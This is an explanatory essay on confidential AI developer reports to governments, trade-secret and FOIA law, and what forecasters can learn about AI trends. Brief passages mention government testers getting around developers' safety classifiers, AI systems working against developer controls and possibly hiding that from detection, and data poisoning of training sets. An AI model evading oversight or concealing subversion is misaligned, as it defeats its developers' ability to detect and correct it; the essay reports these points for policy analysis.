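# Confidential AI developer reports to governments and what the public can know about AI trends

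## What developers tell governments and what forecasters need

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, tell governments things they do not tell the public. California requires them to report serious AI incidents to a state emergency office. The European Union requires them to keep technical files on their models and hand them over when regulators ask. In the United States and Britain, some developers let government staff test unreleased models or safeguards. Most of this information is confidential, and some of it is classified.

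AI forecasters estimate how fast AI is improving and when it will reach a given level of ability. They work mostly from public information, and their estimates can change a lot in a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from Metaculus, a website that collects and combines many people's predictions. The site's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, though the site sets a fairly low bar) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

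Suppose a developer releases a new model without publishing its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). EU law requires the company to record its training resources in a technical file. An official in Brussels can ask for the file, read the figure and see that a public forecast rests on a bad guess. The forecaster may never find out. The information gap is the difference between what officials know from developers and what independent researchers can find out. How much it hurts a forecaster's work depends on whether officials actually hold the kind of figures forecasters need, and whether an outsider could work out the same figures independently.

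### The figures that forecasts run on

To estimate a rate of change, forecasters need comparable measurements repeated over time. If a quantity grows from x₀ to x₁ over t years, its annual growth factor is (x₁/x₀)^(1/t). A small error in that factor becomes a large one after a few years of projection. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown by a factor of roughly four to six a year since 2010. Three more years of growth at those rates would multiply today's compute by anywhere from 64 to 216. A few reliable figures for recent models would narrow that range considerably.

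Many forecasting models start with training compute. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from public evidence that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020. The institute also tracks chips and spending. Forecasters want to know how many chips each company owns and how it divides them between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. Because chips differ in power, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Spending on training runs and data centres gives some idea of how long the growth in compute can continue.

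Inputs alone do not show what the models can do, so forecasters also collect test results by date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a task's length as the time it takes a human professional, and measures the length of task that an AI agent can finish on its own half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace lately. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, instead gather people's predictions, and those depend on measurements that others have made.

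The share of AI research done by AI is harder to measure. If AI speeds up AI research, past growth rates will no longer be a good guide to future growth. Sarma and colleagues consider this share the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and they think developers can track it far more reliably than outsiders can infer it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for this automation and its effects. One is compute spending as a percentage of all AI research spending, which should rise as machines replace researchers. Another is how researchers divide their working time.

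Chan and colleagues also rate how sensitive each metric is for a company. They rate benchmark scores as low in sensitivity, because a company with strong results will want to advertise them. They rate AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, as high. This suggests that the public record is skewed as well as incomplete, because companies may leave out weak results and have the most reason to withhold the metrics closest to how they run their research.

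The last quantity on the list is incidents, cases in which an AI system causes serious harm or works against its developer's controls. Outsiders can count only the cases that become public. Chan and colleagues point out that even a developer's own count may be too low, because a system that tries to subvert research may also try to avoid detection.

Companies have published less of this information lately. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training compute was among the topics they disclosed least about. The two averages are only roughly comparable, because the 2025 edition changed many of its criteria and added companies. A clearer example from the same study is AI21 Labs, which disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024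 and no figure in 2025. AI21 Labs is well behind the frontier, so this omission hardly affects forecasts, but a similar omission by a leading company would matter. Epoch AI's counts of large models can also miss unreleased ones, because they include only models that companies have announced and whose compute Epoch AI can estimate.

### What governments receive

The law requires developers to give governments some information. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a publicly archived copy of the state's frontier AI law, contains two such requirements. Developers must report each critical safety incident, the law's term for certain serious events such as a loss of control that injures someone. The largest developers must also send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning a company's own use of its models, including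 unreleased ones.

Other information comes through voluntary access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their classifiers (filters meant to block dangerous uses) to two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 sets up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and asks participating developers to give the government certain models up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them.

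Companies also write documentation that they keep for inspection. The EU AI Act's annex on this documentation, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the computational resources used for training, the training time and the model's energy consumption. Forecasters would want these figures, but governments may not see them until an official asks for them. Energy consumption is also not a fully independent check on the compute figure, because a provider that does not know its model's energy consumption may base that figure on compute.

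| Information | Main contents | Trend data? |
|---|---|---|
| California incident reports | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether internal use was involved | Only as a count of incidents |
| California internal-use summaries | The developer's summary of its own risk assessments | No required figures; mainly risk and safety practice |
| Voluntary early access | Weaknesses in models and safeguards, test results | Yes, where testers repeat the same tests on successive models |
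| US classified cyber tests | Performance on government tests of cyber ability | Yes, if the tests stay comparable |
| EU technical files | Training compute, training time, energy use | Yes |

California's reports do poorly in this table, but it would be unfair to call that a failure. When an emergency office hears of an incident, it needs to know quickly what happened and whether anyone is in danger. A short, plain statement is enough for that, but it doesn't give forecasters a number to compare with last year's or another company's.

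The problem is worse for internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that neither the California law nor the EU's code of practice for AI developers specifies what companies should disclose about their internal use of models. Two companies could both comply even if one wrote mostly about the tasks its models perform and the other about how it monitors them. There is also no settled definition of internal deployment. Several earlier papers count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code, whether or not customers can use it too. A developer that switched from the narrow definition to the wide one would report a jump in internal use even if its actual use had not changed.

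Their own proposals look much more like measurements. Developers would report the share of their internal inference (the computing used to run models rather than train them) that goes to these internal models, averaged over the month before publication. They would also report scores on a few named benchmarks after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. With a fixed unit and a fixed interval, readers could at least plot a trend.

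Some problems would remain. Chan and colleagues warn that one company may count a quick glance as human review of AI-written code while another counts only a detailed audit, and that benchmark scores vary with the software testers put around a model. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks also often reach their ceiling within two years of release, after which they are of little use for tracking progress.

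A confidential report can matter to a forecast without being trend data. Forecasters who extrapolate assume that the future will continue the past, so they cannot predict a break in the trend. A single incident report about an unreleased model doing something that outsiders thought was years away would be a reason to revise a forecast. Officials who see such a report could have a large advantage over outsiders.

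It is easy to overestimate how much governments learn about ordinary AI trends from confidential reports. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, lists mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles among the minimum measures governments should set up, which suggests that officials do not already have this information. Releasing every file would still leave some uncertainty in public forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

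### Three grounds for withholding

Even when a useful figure reaches a government, the government may withhold it as a trade secret, under an exemption from public-records law, or because it is classified. Different people decide whether each reason applies.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. The company claims that information is a trade secret, the agency holding it decides whether to accept the claim, and a court may make the final decision if someone sues. AI figures could qualify. For example, Charnock and colleagues mention that details of how a developer allocates its compute could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. California lets developers redact trade secrets on their own judgement from documents they must publish themselves, but they must describe and justify each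 redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

Public-records laws give people a right to see government documents, but legislatures write exemptions into them, which agencies apply and courts can review. An exemption can cover a whole class of documents regardless of their contents. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries in this way, so the state can refuse a request for one without showing that it contains a secret.

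In the United States, executive branch officials classify information for reasons of national defence or foreign policy, under criteria that the president sets by executive order. The company that supplied the information does not decide, and it may not want the information kept secret. In the new cyber tests, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and determines which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists piece criticises this arrangement because nobody outside checks the result.

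The federal public-records law is the Freedom of Information Act, or FOIA. It gives anyone a right to the records of federal agencies unless an exemption applies. DOI OIG's *FOIA Exemptions and Exclusions*, a guide from the Interior Department's inspector general, lists nine exemptions, of which four matter most for AI:

- Exemption 1 covers classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute protects from disclosure.
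- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.
- Exemption 5 covers privileged communications within or between agencies, such as drafts and legal advice.

A classification label alone is not enough to withhold information under Exemption 1. The information must be "in fact properly classified", according to the legal wording given in *FOIA Exemptions & Exclusions* from the federal agency CSOSA. Exemption 4 covers more than trade secrets, so a company's spending figures could fall under it even if they reveal no technique. FOIA applies only to records that the federal government holds, so a forecaster cannot use it to get a file that a developer keeps for European regulators or a report in a California state office.

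*Exemption 4* (2024), a set of training slides, explains that most of the exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. The slides also explain that business information is protected because companies will supply accurate information more readily if they trust the government to keep it safe. This is a serious point for anyone who wants more publication, because a developer that gives access voluntarily can stop sharing its figures if they are published, leaving officials as uninformed as forecasters.

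The grounds for withholding can also overlap. If agency staff wrote a memo discussing a new model's cyber test results and its training compute, the agency could cite Exemption 1 for the results, Exemption 4 for the compute figure and Exemption 5 for the staff's advice. A requester who defeats one claim may still get nothing, because another can cover the same passage. Overlapping grounds can also limit what an agency releases when a law requires it to publish. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must produce a yearly report on incidents using anonymised and aggregated information, but it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

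## When a government may publish a company's secrets

In the United States, the Constitution's Takings Clause and FOIA's Exemption 4 both limit what the public can learn from a company's reports to the government. The Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and courts count trade secrets as property, so an official who wants to publish a developer's training compute has to consider whether the government might owe the developer compensation. If the agency is reluctant to release the figure, a forecaster who wants to force its release has to overcome Exemption 4.

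### A promise of secrecy

The leading Takings Clause case on trade secrets, the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), was about pesticides. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data. It sued after Congress, in 1978, let the agency disclose most such data to the public and use one company's data when judging a competitor's application.

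The Court held that if state law treats data as a trade secret, the Takings Clause protects it as property. The Court took its definition of a trade secret from a legal treatise, the Restatement of Torts. A trade secret is any "formula, pattern, device or compilation of information" that a business uses and that gives it a chance to gain an advantage over competitors who lack it. The owner loses this property for good once the secret is out.

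To decide whether publication takes property, courts weigh the economic damage, the character of the government's action, and whether the action upsets the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". The third factor decided Monsanto's case. Whether the company could reasonably expect the EPA to keep its data secret depended on when it submitted the data.

Until October 1972 the pesticide law did not mention disclosure of test data. The Trade Secrets Act made it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but the Court did not treat this as a promise of confidentiality, since Congress could always authorise disclosure later. Monsanto therefore had no claim over its oldest data. From October 1972 to September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law barred the EPA from disclosing any data it agreed were trade secrets, so publishing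 them could be a taking. After September 1978 companies knew in advance that the EPA might publish what they submitted. Monsanto kept submitting data to get its pesticides registered, so it had no claim over its newest data either.

The Court allowed the EPA to publish even the data it had promised to keep secret, as long as the government compensated Monsanto. A lower court had blocked the disclosure rules, but the justices called that an error because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation. The law stayed in force, although the legal scholar Julius Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, describes the Court as having struck down part of it.

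The terms on which officials collect figures from AI developers are therefore very important. If a federal agency collects training compute figures under a written promise of secrecy, Congress could still make them public, but the government might then owe the developers compensation. California's exemption of incident reports from its public records law looks similar, but a court would have to decide whether it amounts to a promise.

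### An expectation without a promise

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's additives, in descending order of amount. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The state did not promise lasting secrecy, so the companies had been warned of possible disclosure, and the same kind of warning had defeated Monsanto's claim over its newest data. The companies still won in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts.

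Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, thought the cases differed fundamentally because Monsanto had already handed over its data in return for registrations, whereas the tobacco companies were trying to avoid handing over their lists at all. He reasoned that a state cannot remove an owner's expectation of secrecy simply by passing a law that announces the disclosure, so he looked at "the whole of our legal tradition". Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets. Texas collected lists for each brand but did not publish those that were trade secrets, and federal food law let manufacturers write "spices, flavoring, and coloring" without naming each one. He therefore concluded that the companies could reasonably expect their lists to stay secret.

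The possible damage was also large. Competitors had analysed the chemistry of each other's cigarettes but could not work out the recipes from the results, and an ingredient list would have made this much easier. An AI developer could make a similar argument. Rivals can test its released model, and if they also knew how much compute was used to train it, they could estimate how efficient the developer's training methods are.

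Still, the decision is an unreliable guide. Micah Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that no other court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets, and that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought public disclosure destroyed the whole property and was therefore automatically a taking, while the other, Torruella, weighed the usual three factors. AI developers would also have a shorter tradition of secrecy to point to. AI21 Labs, for example, was still publishing its training compute in 2024.

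### What "confidential" means in a records request

The Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made Exemption 4 easier for agencies to use. The case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating shop had received in food-stamp payments from 2005 to 2010, and the department refused to say.

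Until then, most courts had followed a test from 1974. Business information that a company had to give the government counted as confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or cause "substantial harm" to the company's competitive position. At the newspaper's trial, witnesses explained that grocery chains use models to estimate their rivals' sales when choosing where to build, and that real sales figures would make those models much more accurate. The judge accepted that releasing the figures could do some competitive harm but found that the harm would not be substantial, and ordered disclosure.

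The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the exemption does not contain the words "substantial harm". It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The justices did not decide whether a company loses protection if it hands over private information without that assurance, because the shops had received assurances for decades. A guide by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, also titled *Exemption 4*, notes that the federal appeals court in Washington has since declined to settle the question.

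Requesters could once win by showing that disclosure would do little harm. Now the main evidence is whether the company usually keeps the information secret, which the company controls.

An amendment to FOIA may restore some of the access that requesters lost. Since 2016, an agency that withholds a record has had to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. The Supreme Court did not apply this rule because the newspaper had filed its request earlier. Lower courts disagree about which interest Exemption 4 protects. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense*, a federal judge in California held that it protects confidentiality itself. On that reading the amendment adds almost nothing, because releasing a confidential figure always ends its confidentiality. In 2019 a judge in Washington, D.C., instead required an agency to explain how release would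 harm the company's business or another interest the exemption protects.

According to the *Exemption 4* guide, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, is the highest court to rule on the question so far. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), it held that the exemption protects the company's commercial or financial interests. But it refused to require a measurable loss of value, and it accepted that anything that helps competitors hurts the company. Where courts follow this view, an agency must again explain the harm, but it no longer has to show that the harm is substantial.

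### A request for one developer's training compute

Suppose a developer tells a federal agency that it used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its latest model. A forecaster requests the figure under FOIA, and the agency wants to withhold it under Exemption 4.

The agency might first argue that the figure is a trade secret. This could work under the Restatement definition. Hattingh argues that almost any commercially valuable secret can qualify, including compute and even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability. The appeals court in Washington uses a narrower definition in FOIA cases, under which a trade secret must be a plan, formula, process or device with a direct connection to making the product. A training recipe would meet this definition, but a total number of operations probably would not, because it shows only how much computing the developer did and not what the computing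 was for.

Capability results fit the narrow definition even less well. That court refused to treat health and safety data from clinical studies as trade secrets because their connection to the production process was "tangential at best", and a model's test scores have a similarly weak connection to how the model is built. A capability also usually stops being secret once the developer releases the model and outsiders can test it, whereas training compute can stay secret for years after release.

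If the trade secret claim fails, the agency can still argue that the figure is confidential commercial information. It must first show that the figure is commercial, and a recent case makes this harder. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job type, sex and race. It held that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. The headcounts met neither condition. The hours of guarding a security firm can sell depend on its number of guards, but also on schedules, wages and overheads, which the reports left out.

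A forecaster could make the same argument about training compute, which affects what a developer can sell but alone reveals nothing about prices, customers or profits. The developer could reasonably reply that the Ninth Circuit also counted inventories and supply chains as commercial, and that if it rented its chips from a cloud company, the compute figure partly describes a purchase. Other courts have read "commercial" broadly, and one applied it to nuclear plant safety reports because their release could affect the utilities' fortunes. The forecaster would probably lose on this point in most courts but would have a better chance in the Ninth Circuit. That precedent may not be secure, since Mitchell's *Ninth Circuit Decision on EEO-1 Reports Is In* reports a further procedural development in the case after the ruling.

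The figure must also come from outside the federal government. A number in the developer's own report meets this requirement, but an estimate that agency staff made from their own evidence might not, even if it was close to the true figure. One court held that the terms of Federal Reserve loans did not come from the borrowing banks, because the Reserve Banks created those terms when they granted the loans.

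Next, to show that the figure is confidential, the developer would point out that few employees know it and that the company has never published it. Public estimates by groups such as Epoch AI would not help the forecaster much. The grocery chains were already estimating each other's sales, and the Department of Agriculture's witnesses treated the improvement from estimates to real figures, which is what the forecaster wants, as part of the harm. The developer's own past publications would help the forecaster more, because a company that published the figure for its last three models could hardly say it customarily keeps such figures private. The confidentiality claim is strong if the agency promised secrecy. If the agency demanded the figure without promising secrecy, the claim would turn on the question the Supreme Court left open.

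Finally, the agency has to explain what harm disclosure would cause, at least in courts that enforce the 2016 amendment. This is easy for a current model, since rivals would learn how much the developer is putting into each generation, but harder for a model three years old. Old figures are still useful for estimating growth, so a forecaster may do better to ask for them than for new ones.

Agencies must notify a company before releasing information that might fall under Exemption 4, and the company can object and then sue to prevent release. In the contractor case, the Department of Labor released the reports of companies that did not object and withheld 16,755 reports from the 4,141 companies that did. If AI developers responded the same way, the forecaster would get figures only from those that did not object, and these might not be the developers at the frontier.

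### xAI's lawsuit against California

California's AB 2013, a 2024 law in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data themselves, so the information doesn't pass through a government as it does in the cases above. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information, and how many data points there are. Forecasters can use the number of data points to help estimate training compute. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and lets developers give ranges for datasets that keep changing.

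AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that its choice and use of datasets are secrets, and that forced publication takes them without payment. It also claims that the law compels speech and is too vague. California replies that people need this information to choose between AI products. On appeal, it has argued that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports.

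In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified any of its own. The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter competitively, without alleging that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He thought the speech claim had a "distinct possibility" of success, which was not enough to suspend the law. xAI appealed, and on 18 November 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

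The ruling does not settle how a court would treat a demand for exact figures. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that companies can more easily claim specific details as trade secrets than general descriptions, because a rival can copy details. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries under AB 2013, and he thinks it would be highly unusual for that level of detail to count as a secret. An exact training compute figure is more specific than anything in such a summary. A developer could identify the figure precisely in court, which xAI failed to do with its datasets, but would then have to show that keeping it secret has value.

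### How exemptions shape later claims

In 2025 Hattingh examined bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois that would make developers publish their safety protocols but let them redact trade secrets. He warns that if redactions always prevail, developers will build their businesses in reliance on them. If a later legislature wants more disclosure, those companies will have a reasonable expectation of secrecy, which a takings claim requires.

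How far this worry goes depends on which precedent a court follows. In *Monsanto*, Congress withdrew the promise of secrecy in 1978 and owed nothing for disclosing data submitted afterwards. By that reasoning, a state could change the rules for next year's documents, whatever its old law exempted. Only something like the tobacco decision, where a long habit of protection covered future disclosures too, would prevent this. But for information that a government has already collected under a promise of secrecy, the worry applies under either decision. If an agency gathered compute figures under such a promise from 2027 to 2030 and Congress then opened the records, the public series might have to start in 2031 unless the government paid compensation or the developers consented. A forecaster would then need to wait several more years to measure a growth rate.

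Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception, under which a developer could not redact a trade secret if the public needed it to be "reasonably" informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. He also wants the state attorney general to be able to challenge redactions. The developer would submit its redactions and reasons, and the attorney general would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could defend its redactions or suggest another way to give the public the information, and would then publish the revised document. Rules on hazardous chemicals already work similarly, and they also let members of the public request a challenge.

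These proposals would help forecasters less than they would help people who study safety practices. They apply to documents that developers must publish, so confidential reports would stay confidential. A developer could also plausibly argue that the public can understand a model's risks without knowing its exact training compute.

Developers can argue for strong trade secret protection because other laws protect little of their work. Musser explains that model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, probably cannot have copyright because no human wrote them, and that patents do not cover abstract ideas such as new algorithms. Much of a developer's advantage comes from choosing data well, spending heavily on computing and knowing how to run large projects, and trade secret law is often the only law that protects these. Disclosure can also help attackers, since someone who knows how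 a developer collects its data can plant corrupted examples where the developer will find them.

This argument is persuasive for weights, data sources and training methods. It is weaker for a compute total, which would not help anyone corrupt a dataset or copy a model. The developer's best remaining argument is that rivals would learn its spending and plans, but that matters less as the figure ages.

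Musser suggests that legislators who want to keep the option of publishing should avoid promising secrecy and should set up a procedure for compensation, as Congress did for pesticides. Avoiding promises of secrecy works best where developers must report or want something in return, such as a licence. It works badly for voluntary testing, which developers can refuse. Even where a licence is required, some scholars think the government is not allowed to make companies give up their secrets to get one.

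### Whether anyone owns a total

Suppose the agency adds up the training compute of all frontier developers and publishes only the total. Under the Restatement definition, the total is hard to call anyone's trade secret, because none of the companies knew it, used it in its business or did anything to keep it secret.

A published total can still reveal a company's secret figure. If only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. The risk is smaller with more companies, but it remains if one company is much larger than the rest. Suppose three developers use 80, 12 and 8 units of compute. The developer that used 12 can subtract its own figure from the published total of 100 and get 88, which is only 10 per cent above the largest developer's true figure. The largest developer could reasonably object to publishing the total, even though the total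 is not its property.

FOIA decisions support the same conclusion. The *Exemption 4* guide describes a case in which a court let an agency delete cost figures from its own audit of a contractor because readers could have used them to work out the company's data. In another case, an audit of a hospital fell outside the exemption because agency staff had added their own analysis instead of only summarising what the hospital supplied. A total would probably fall outside the exemption if it hid each company's figure, but it might not if a rival could work out those figures from it.

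The tobacco case offers a practical precedent for publishing combined information. Federal law at the time required only a combined list of the additives in all cigarettes, with hundreds of entries and no brand or manufacturer named. The First Circuit noted that the companies had complied and never challenged the requirement. It did not rule that combined figures are always safe, and the tobacco list contained ingredients rather than a total. Massachusetts had found the list inadequate because it wanted to study particular brands. Someone forecasting industry-wide growth could do more with a combined figure, though the total might rise only because more companies were training models.

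However, a forecaster usually cannot get such a total through FOIA, because it generally gives access to existing records and does not require an agency to calculate one.

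## The 2023 US order to report large training runs

From October 2023 to January 2025, the US Commerce Department was under orders to collect figures it could have used to calculate such a total. In Executive Order 14110, a broad directive on AI policy, President Biden told the department to make companies report large training runs and large clusters of AI chips. This scheme came closer to producing trend data than any other US reporting scheme so far. But only one round of answers is on record, and Commerce seems never to have published a figure from it.

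### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. This meant a model trained on broad data and useful for many purposes, with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights). It also had to be good at tasks that posed a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or be easy to modify so that it was. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report it too, whether or not they trained models.

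The order also set computing thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department defined its own. A rule proposed in September 2024 would have changed some of them.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
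| Cluster's maximum speed | 10²⁰ operations a second | More than 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits a second, in a single data centre | Over 300 gigabits a second, with no single-site condition |

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the cluster threshold was equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for a training run in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or just under twelve days. But H100s are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and neither text specified which kind to count. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would exceed the threshold if 8-bit operations were counted, but not if 16-bit operations were.

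The cluster reports would have been more useful to a forecaster than the model reports. They had to give each cluster's location and total computing power, so an official could have added up the figures and compared the totals from year to year. For models, companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who owned and held the model weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-teaming (tests that look for a model's flaws and dangers). The order did not specifically require companies to report training compute. A company had to know roughly how much it was using to tell whether it was over the threshold, but it could in principle report a run without giving the number unless Commerce asked for it.

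### The proposed quarterly reports

The order required reports "on an ongoing basis" but set no interval. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that surveys defence-related industries and controls exports, proposed a quarterly schedule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would email the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any training runs or clusters over the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

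Outsiders usually learn about a training run when the developer releases the model, if at all. Under this schedule, officials could have known about a run up to six months before it started. That advance notice is probably more useful for predicting next year's models than an exact figure for a model already released.

The bureau's questions had to cover the same topics as the order's model reports, plus anything else about safety, reliability or national security. These topics did not include the computing power of clusters, even though the order required companies to report it. The bureau could still have asked about it, because the list of topics was only a minimum.

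The proposal did settle one measurement problem. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and the bureau told companies to count this as two operations. A company that counted it as one would report half as much compute as a rival for the same work. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 5× a year, a factor of two is about five months of growth. Other differences remained. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, told the bureau that there were several ways to calculate compute. It recommended the principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed on after the bureau's first survey. Answers to that first survey may therefore not be fully comparable.

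Even a complete set of reports would need careful interpretation, because it would leave out every run below the threshold. Suppose only one developer reports a run one year, of 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The next year it reports a run of 8 × 10²⁶, and three smaller developers cross the threshold for the first time with runs of 1.2 × 10²⁶ each. The largest run has doubled, but the average reported run has fallen to 2.9 × 10²⁶.

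### Who can lift the secrecy

The bureau planned to treat everything companies submitted as confidential. Its authority to demand the information came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. That law also has a secrecy clause.

The clause, section 705(d), appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It protects information that the president considers confidential or that the company supplying it asks to keep confidential. Officials may publish such information only if the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

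The Bureau of Industry and Security's survey regulations, *15 CFR Part 702*, make every answer confidential without companies having to ask. The regulations also delegate the president's power to lift this confidentiality to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs the bureau. The Under Secretary could release the figures, but only on national defence grounds. An Under Secretary who wanted to do so could perhaps argue that the country will prepare better for advanced AI if outside analysts have good numbers.

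A forecaster using FOIA would have a weaker case here than in the training compute example above. In that example, the agency relied on Exemption 4, and the forecaster could dispute whether the figure was commercial or whether releasing an old one would do any harm. Those arguments would not help here, because the agency would cite Exemption 3 on the grounds that the Defense Production Act itself forbids disclosure. The bureau already tells companies that FOIA requesters cannot obtain their survey answers.

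The secrecy also outlasts the order, because it comes from the statute and the survey regulations. If Congress made the files public now, companies could cite a written promise of confidentiality much like the one that protected some of Monsanto's data, and the government might owe them compensation.

### What Commerce collected

The bureau sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports, "especially AI safety test results". The bureau confirmed in September that it had collected information this way, but did not say how many companies it had asked or what they answered.

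The answers may have contained little about finished models. In its September proposal, the bureau wrote that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". If so, officials would have learned more from the survey about what companies were planning. Forecasters would value that information, but it is hard to turn into a growth rate.

The closest the bureau came to publishing a result was its assessment, in the same Federal Register notice, that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is too wide to be much use. For its statement about models in use, the bureau cited a public survey of large models by Epoch AI instead of its own survey, perhaps because of confidentiality. Still, it was strange for an agency that could compel answers from developers to rely publicly on an estimate by outsiders.

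In late 2024 the Institute for Law & AI expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped the proposal. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the proposed quarterly rule never took effect. It would have added a section 702.7 to the bureau's survey regulations, but these still ended at section 702.6 in July 2026, according to the government's online text, eCFR's *Title 15*. If the rule had been in force from the start of 2025, officials would by now have seven rounds of notifications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 resemble those in Biden's order, though the newer order relies on voluntary cooperation.

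No FOIA request for the companies' answers seems to have become public either. One lawsuit sought related records. In November 2023 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative advocacy group, asked Commerce for records on its legal authority to demand the reports, along with senior officials' emails and policy memos. It sued on 10 January 2024 because the department had not responded in time. The group did not ask for company reports, and none existed when it sued, because the survey went out sixteen days later.

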